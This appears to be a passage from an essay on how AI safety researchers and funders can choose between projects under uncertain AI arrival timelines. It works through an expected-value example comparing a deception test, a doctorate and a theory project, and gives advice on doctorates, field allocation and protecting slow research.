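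The answer changes if the delay comes when AI can already do good research. If AI sped up each step of the theory tenfold, two extra years after that point would add twenty years of progress instead of two, which is all the serial work in the earlier example. For this to work, governments would have to stop companies from building more capable AI while still letting safety researchers use what already existed. People would also have to trust the AI to choose the definitions and do the proofs.

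MIRI wants a much longer halt than Amodei does. It sets no end date because it would lift the halt only when people understood AI far better and could keep dangerous systems away from reckless users. Soares and Yudkowsky also hope to make people more intelligent, which could itself take decades. A delay of a year or two would do little for that unless people used it to negotiate a longer one.

Some researchers think time to change institutions matters more than time for alignment research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new nonprofit, STABL argues that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than technological progress will. STABL agrees that slowing down can provide valuable time. It considers society's resilience the most neglected defence, and warns against preserving present arrangements for their own sake. If STABL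 is right, the deadline may be later than forecasts of AI's abilities suggest, and an extra year would be most valuable to the organisations that have to adapt.

Anthropic and OpenAI made promises about inspection in September, which don't by themselves give anyone more time. Inspection could still help, because governments would need evidence like METR's report on Anthropic to decide when to slow development. But they would also need the kind of evidence Anthropic redacted from it.

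## How can a researcher or a funder make the choice?

The researcher can't control whether governments delay AI, so she has to choose between her projects using the forecasts she has now. She can do it in seven steps:

1. Write down a timeline, as the chance that transformative AI has still not arrived after 3 years, 7 years, 50 years and so on.
2. Estimate each project's payoff lag, including the time other people need to adopt the result.
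3. Estimate how much good the result would do if it came in time, allowing for the chance that the project fails for some other reason.
4. Keep only the part of that good that nobody else would have done.
5. Raise or lower the figure for personal fit, meaning how much more or less she would achieve than a typical person doing the same work.
6. Multiply by the chance of being in time, and add what AI systems might make of the work if she doesn't finish it.
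7. Change each input within the range she finds believable, and note which changes alter the ranking.

She doesn't need her own forecast for step 1. Ord thinks it's reasonable to mix the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made in 2023, and she could do the same with newer ones. It's better to average the chances they give for each date than to average their medians, which gives a single year and loses the small chances of very early and very late arrival.

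### Three projects under two forecasts

Suppose the researcher could also take a five-year doctorate in interpretability. This example uses Ord's March forecast as the late one and Kokotajlo's as the early one. All the payoffs and adjustments below are invented.

She expects to spend two years building the deception test and a third year waiting for a company to adopt it. She allows two years after the doctorate for a company to start using the results. The theory takes fifty years, with other people's help. Because the projects take up different amounts of her time, she estimates what each year of her own work would add. Otherwise the theory might look best just because it would take up her whole career.

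Companies are building their own tests, so she thinks half of her test's benefit would happen without her. She expects to be typical at testing and interpretability but a slightly weaker theorist than most. She adds 20 units to the theory project for the chance that a handoff to AI saves it if people run out of time, and nothing to the other two projects, which AI could probably continue just as well without her.

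| | Deception test | Doctorate | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff lag | 3 years | 7 years | 50 years |
| Payoff per year of work, if in time | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| Share nobody else would supply | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Personal fit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Adjusted payoff | 100 | 160 | 360 |
| Value if only AI can finish it | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Chance of being in time, late forecast | 90% | 71% | 25% |
| **Expected value, late forecast** | 90 | 114 | 105 |
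| Chance of being in time, early forecast | 70% | 36% | at most 10% |
| **Expected value, early forecast** | 70 | 58 | at most 54 |

For example, the sum for the theory under the late forecast is 360 × 25% + 20 × 75%, or 105. She should take the doctorate if she believes the late forecast and build the test if she believes the early one. If she can't decide which to believe, she can give each a weight. The doctorate is better if the late forecast gets more than a third of the weight.

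She can judge how much to rely on the ranking by finding the payoffs at which it would change. On the late forecast, the doctorate beats the test as long as its adjusted payoff is above about 127, but on the early forecast it would need about 194. The theory would overtake the doctorate on the late forecast if its payoff rose about 10%, from 360 to just over 396, and her estimate could easily be off by that much because nobody has written the theory yet. On the early forecast, the theory would need a payoff of at least 520 to beat the test.

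The estimate of what other people will do matters just as much. If more than about 63% of the test's benefit would exist only if she built it, she should build it under either forecast. If that share is below about 41%, she shouldn't build it under either. The arrival date affects her choice between the test and the doctorate only when the share falls between those figures. She could learn a good deal about the share in a few weeks by asking people at AI companies what they plan to build, but asking won't tell her when AI will arrive. She should therefore check the share first.

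The ranking also covers only the projects she thought of. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a range whose middle is a 50% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028. If that AI's arrival is the deadline, the three-year test is worth less than 50. Helping a company adopt an existing test might take six months and be worth 70 per year of work if finished in time. If that 50% chance is spread evenly over the 13 months to the end of 2027, the job has a 77% chance of being finished in time and is worth about 54, more than the three-year test.

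### Is a doctorate worth starting?

Advice on doctorates is divided. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* points out that they take 3 to 7 years, a long time if AI may come soon. It argues that people in machine learning and AI safety care more about good work than degrees, and recommends direct work to anyone who mainly wants skills or credibility. *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* warns that a large model could solve a student's problem halfway through a four-year project. It suggests choosing problems that "age well", including ones in evaluation, data and safety.

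*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues instead that a person's fit with a particular doctorate can easily matter more than matching a career to the median arrival date for AGI. But it accepts that very short timelines count against a doctorate taken purely to build skills. If today's methods lead directly to AGI, the most relevant models will be in companies, where academics have trouble working on them. Very short timelines also make it a clearer mistake to start a doctorate without checking whether one could go straight into the job one wants.

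A rough calculation shows how much a doctorate must raise a researcher's productivity to be worth the time. Suppose a student does no useful research during a five-year doctorate, then works for fifteen years, and count each year of work only if AI hasn't arrived by then. On the late forecast, she gives up about 4.5 expected years of useful work and has about 8.3 left afterwards, so the doctorate must make her about 55% more productive. On the early forecast, she gives up about 3.7 years and has about 3.7 left, so it must double her productivity. If she works at half her normal rate during the doctorate, the required gains fall by half, to about 27% and 50%.

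Whether a doctorate can do that depends on the person and the job. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that the alternatives are usually much worse at training people to lead research, but it also says a doctorate is not the best preparation for most roles. A student who wants to choose research problems and direct a team might become twice as productive, but someone who already writes good research software and wants to keep doing that probably would not. This supports the view that fit matters more than the forecast, since switching forecasts changes the required gain by only a factor of two.

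Students can also leave a doctorate more easily than a five-year commitment suggests. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* says they can go if timelines shorten or a better job comes up, though leaving might upset a supervisor and make things harder for other students interested in safety. A student who leaves mainly loses the chance to have spent that time on something else. A researcher could apply now and keep looking for direct work until the program begins.

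The choice also depends on a person's experience. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a senior government official has far more influence now than a new graduate.

A graduate who wants to help soon has options besides a shorter research project. Todd said many safety organisations lack people for communications, policy, and operations such as management, hiring and accounting. He thought people could move into these roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. For someone who would need five years to become a good researcher, one of these jobs may be the best option if the early forecast is right.

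### What should a whole field do?

A field can prepare for several possible arrival dates of advanced AI at once, and usually should, because each kind of work has diminishing returns. A single researcher generally has to specialise, and she may finish neither project if she divides her time between one suited to short timelines and one suited to long timelines. She should instead base her choice on what the field lacks.

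*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in other safety work, such as policy and advocacy. Its list of active organisations includes about 122 technical staff in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 8 in agent foundations and 4 at the Alignment Research Center. The last two groups, which both do theoretical work, made up about 2% of the technical staff.

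The numbers are rough, intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, with all 40 of Anthropic's people counted under interpretability. One commenter thought the true total could be 50–100% higher. Arb Research, which reviews technical safety work each year, counted more than 500 people as working "in some sense" on one activity, adjusting models by training them on judgements of their output. Arb's count included the teams at AI companies that prepare models for release, and the numbers here probably leave out many of those people. The figure for theory is also out of date, because Resolution's agent foundations team alone has five members.

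The counts are still good enough to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose, as in Cotton-Barratt's models, that each 1% increase in effort on a problem does the same amount of good however many people already work on it. Suppose also that a 1% increase in near-term work does nine times as much good as a 1% increase in theory. One more person adds about 8% to a group of 12 theorists but only about 0.17% to the other 588 people. The percentage increase is 49 times larger for theory, and each 1% does a ninth as much good, so the new person does about five times as much good by working on theory.

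On these assumptions, near-term work should still have 90% of the field, or 540 of the 600 people. Theory has room for about 48 more. But if 200 people saw the same figures and all became theorists, theory would have far too many people, so the researcher should ask groups and funders who else is about to join.

The result reverses if a 1% increase in near-term work does more than 49 times as much good as a 1% increase in theory. Someone who thinks agent foundations is the wrong approach could believe that. The assumption about returns could also fail if the few existing theorists have no time to train anyone, or if nobody has a promising problem to give a newcomer. The researcher's fit may matter more than the difference between the fields. Someone who is ten times better at evaluations than at theory would do more good in evaluations, even if a typical newcomer would do five times as much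 good in theory.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2025) faced a similar choice when it decided to concentrate on AGI. It thought that AGI by 2030 was plausible and that too few people were working on the risks. It admitted that the decision would leave careers advice in other areas more neglected. One commenter replied that newer projects could not quickly replace an advice service refined over thirteen years, and that people working on nuclear and biological risks would still matter even if AI was five years away. The commenter was asking what would be missing after the change, which is a separate question from whether AI safety deserved more effort.

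Good figures on how funding is divided between research agendas are harder to find, and Arb Research doesn't collect them. Grants differ greatly in length and size. Resolution has $108 million guaranteed, while the four Canadian projects described in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Justine Brooks, 2026) will each receive up to $165,000 for one year. Those projects draw on game theory, statistics and physics, so short grants can pay for theoretical work. But a theorist who must show results within a year may avoid the questions least likely to produce any in that time.

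A funder can follow the same seven steps for each proposal and then back several, giving more money to work that few others support. It can also offset the pressure of short grants by promising funding for several years and agreeing at the start what the researchers must learn for the later payments to continue. Forethought thinks that funders, unlike experienced researchers, have more leverage if AI arrives later, which is another reason for them to fund slow work. Ord wants funders and careers advisers to consider the whole portfolio, including projects that would help if AI takes longer.

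### How to protect a slow project

A researcher who chooses foundational research can reduce what she would lose if AI came early, for example by finding out quickly whether the research can work. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends ordering tasks by how much they reveal per unit of time, highest first.

Suppose the next stage of the theory has two parts that she can do in either order. Proving theorems about idealised agents would take four years, with an 80% chance of success. Checking whether anything inside a trained network matches her definition of a goal would take one year, with a 40% chance. If she starts with the check, it has a 60% chance of failing and saving her four years of proofs, for an expected saving of 2.4 years. If she starts with the proofs, the expected saving is only 0.2 years.

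The step most likely to fail should usually come first, unless it is very long and only slightly riskier than a short one. Steinhardt says he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and then finished a project every four months on average. He adds that other changes also helped, so his experience is only weak evidence for the method.

Early partial results could also change the ranking of the three projects. If the theory produced a way to check other people's deception tests after seven years, and this accounted for a fifth of its payoff (72 of the 360), the theory's expected value would rise to about 138 on the late forecast, well above the doctorate's 114. On the early forecast it would rise to at most 73, compared with the test's 70. She should make sure that someone wants the early result, because it would weigh heavily in her decision.

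Other people can continue the work only if she writes it down. She should publish her definitions, the simple cases she used to test them, and the approaches that failed, with the reasons. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history of the field's research directions, finds that they rarely end outright. More often, another line of research absorbs them or they become less prominent. A good record would let somebody resume work on the theory even if she had moved on. MIRI kept its project secret, which left outsiders with much less to use.

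A slow project should also depend as little as possible on today's companies, laws and model designs. A theory that applies only to transformers, for example, could be out of date before anyone finishes it. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote his essay there were no large language models or transformers. By 2035, China may have caught up in making chips, and the public may demand much stricter laws. He advises people preparing for later dates to be more open to approaches that wouldn't work in today's world.

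Finally, she can decide in advance what would make her stop. 80,000 Hours planned to identify signs that its new strategy was going wrong, while keeping a fairly high threshold for changing it. She might write that she will leave the theory if, by the end of 2028, she has found nothing in a trained network that matches her definition and she can explain why similar definitions would also fail. The explanation matters because one failed attempt tests only one version of an idea. Steinhardt compares such an attempt to trying 0.1% of the ways to carry out an approach, and asks why each attempt failed before giving up on the rest.

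She can set a condition for the forecast in the same way. In the example, she would leave a doctorate she had just begun if she gave the late forecast less than a third of the weight. Forecasts can shift back, so she might wait until the weight had stayed below a third for six months. If AI could arrive within a year, six months is too long, and she should set a shorter wait before she begins.

### Errors that distort the choice

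Many people plan for a single year, although even the likeliest four-year presidential term had only a 35% chance in Kokotajlo's March forecast. 80,000 Hours suggests checking whether one's actions match one's "best-guess timelines", which is useful if the guess is a full probability distribution.

Naming a single date can also damage the reputation of people who use it. Ord expects some people to dismiss the forecasters behind *AI 2027* if 2027 passes quietly, because news reports treated an illustrative scenario as a prediction. A group that raises money by naming a year may struggle to raise more after that year passes.

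People also defend work because they have already put years into it. The researcher should ignore those years and ask what the remaining work would achieve, which will often favour finishing. In the example, a five-year doctorate is worth 800 in total, or 160 a year. If she has done three years and would lose everything by leaving, the last two are worth 400 each. Only four years of the payoff lag remain, so she has about a 58% chance of being in time on the early forecast. The expected value is 232 a year, against 70 for the test, so she should finish even though, on that forecast, she shouldn't have started. The same reasoning does very little to support continuing with a theory that has forty-five years left after the first five.

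Near-term researchers are more likely to call work urgent because they can measure it. A test produces a score every week, and a rising score feels like progress towards a deadline. But the test isn't urgent if no company would change its plans because of the score. Published surveys of the field can encourage this mistake. The *Methodology* page of Arb Research's review says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people can already write papers about. A researcher who looks for gaps only among the listed agendas could miss a problem that nobody can measure yet.
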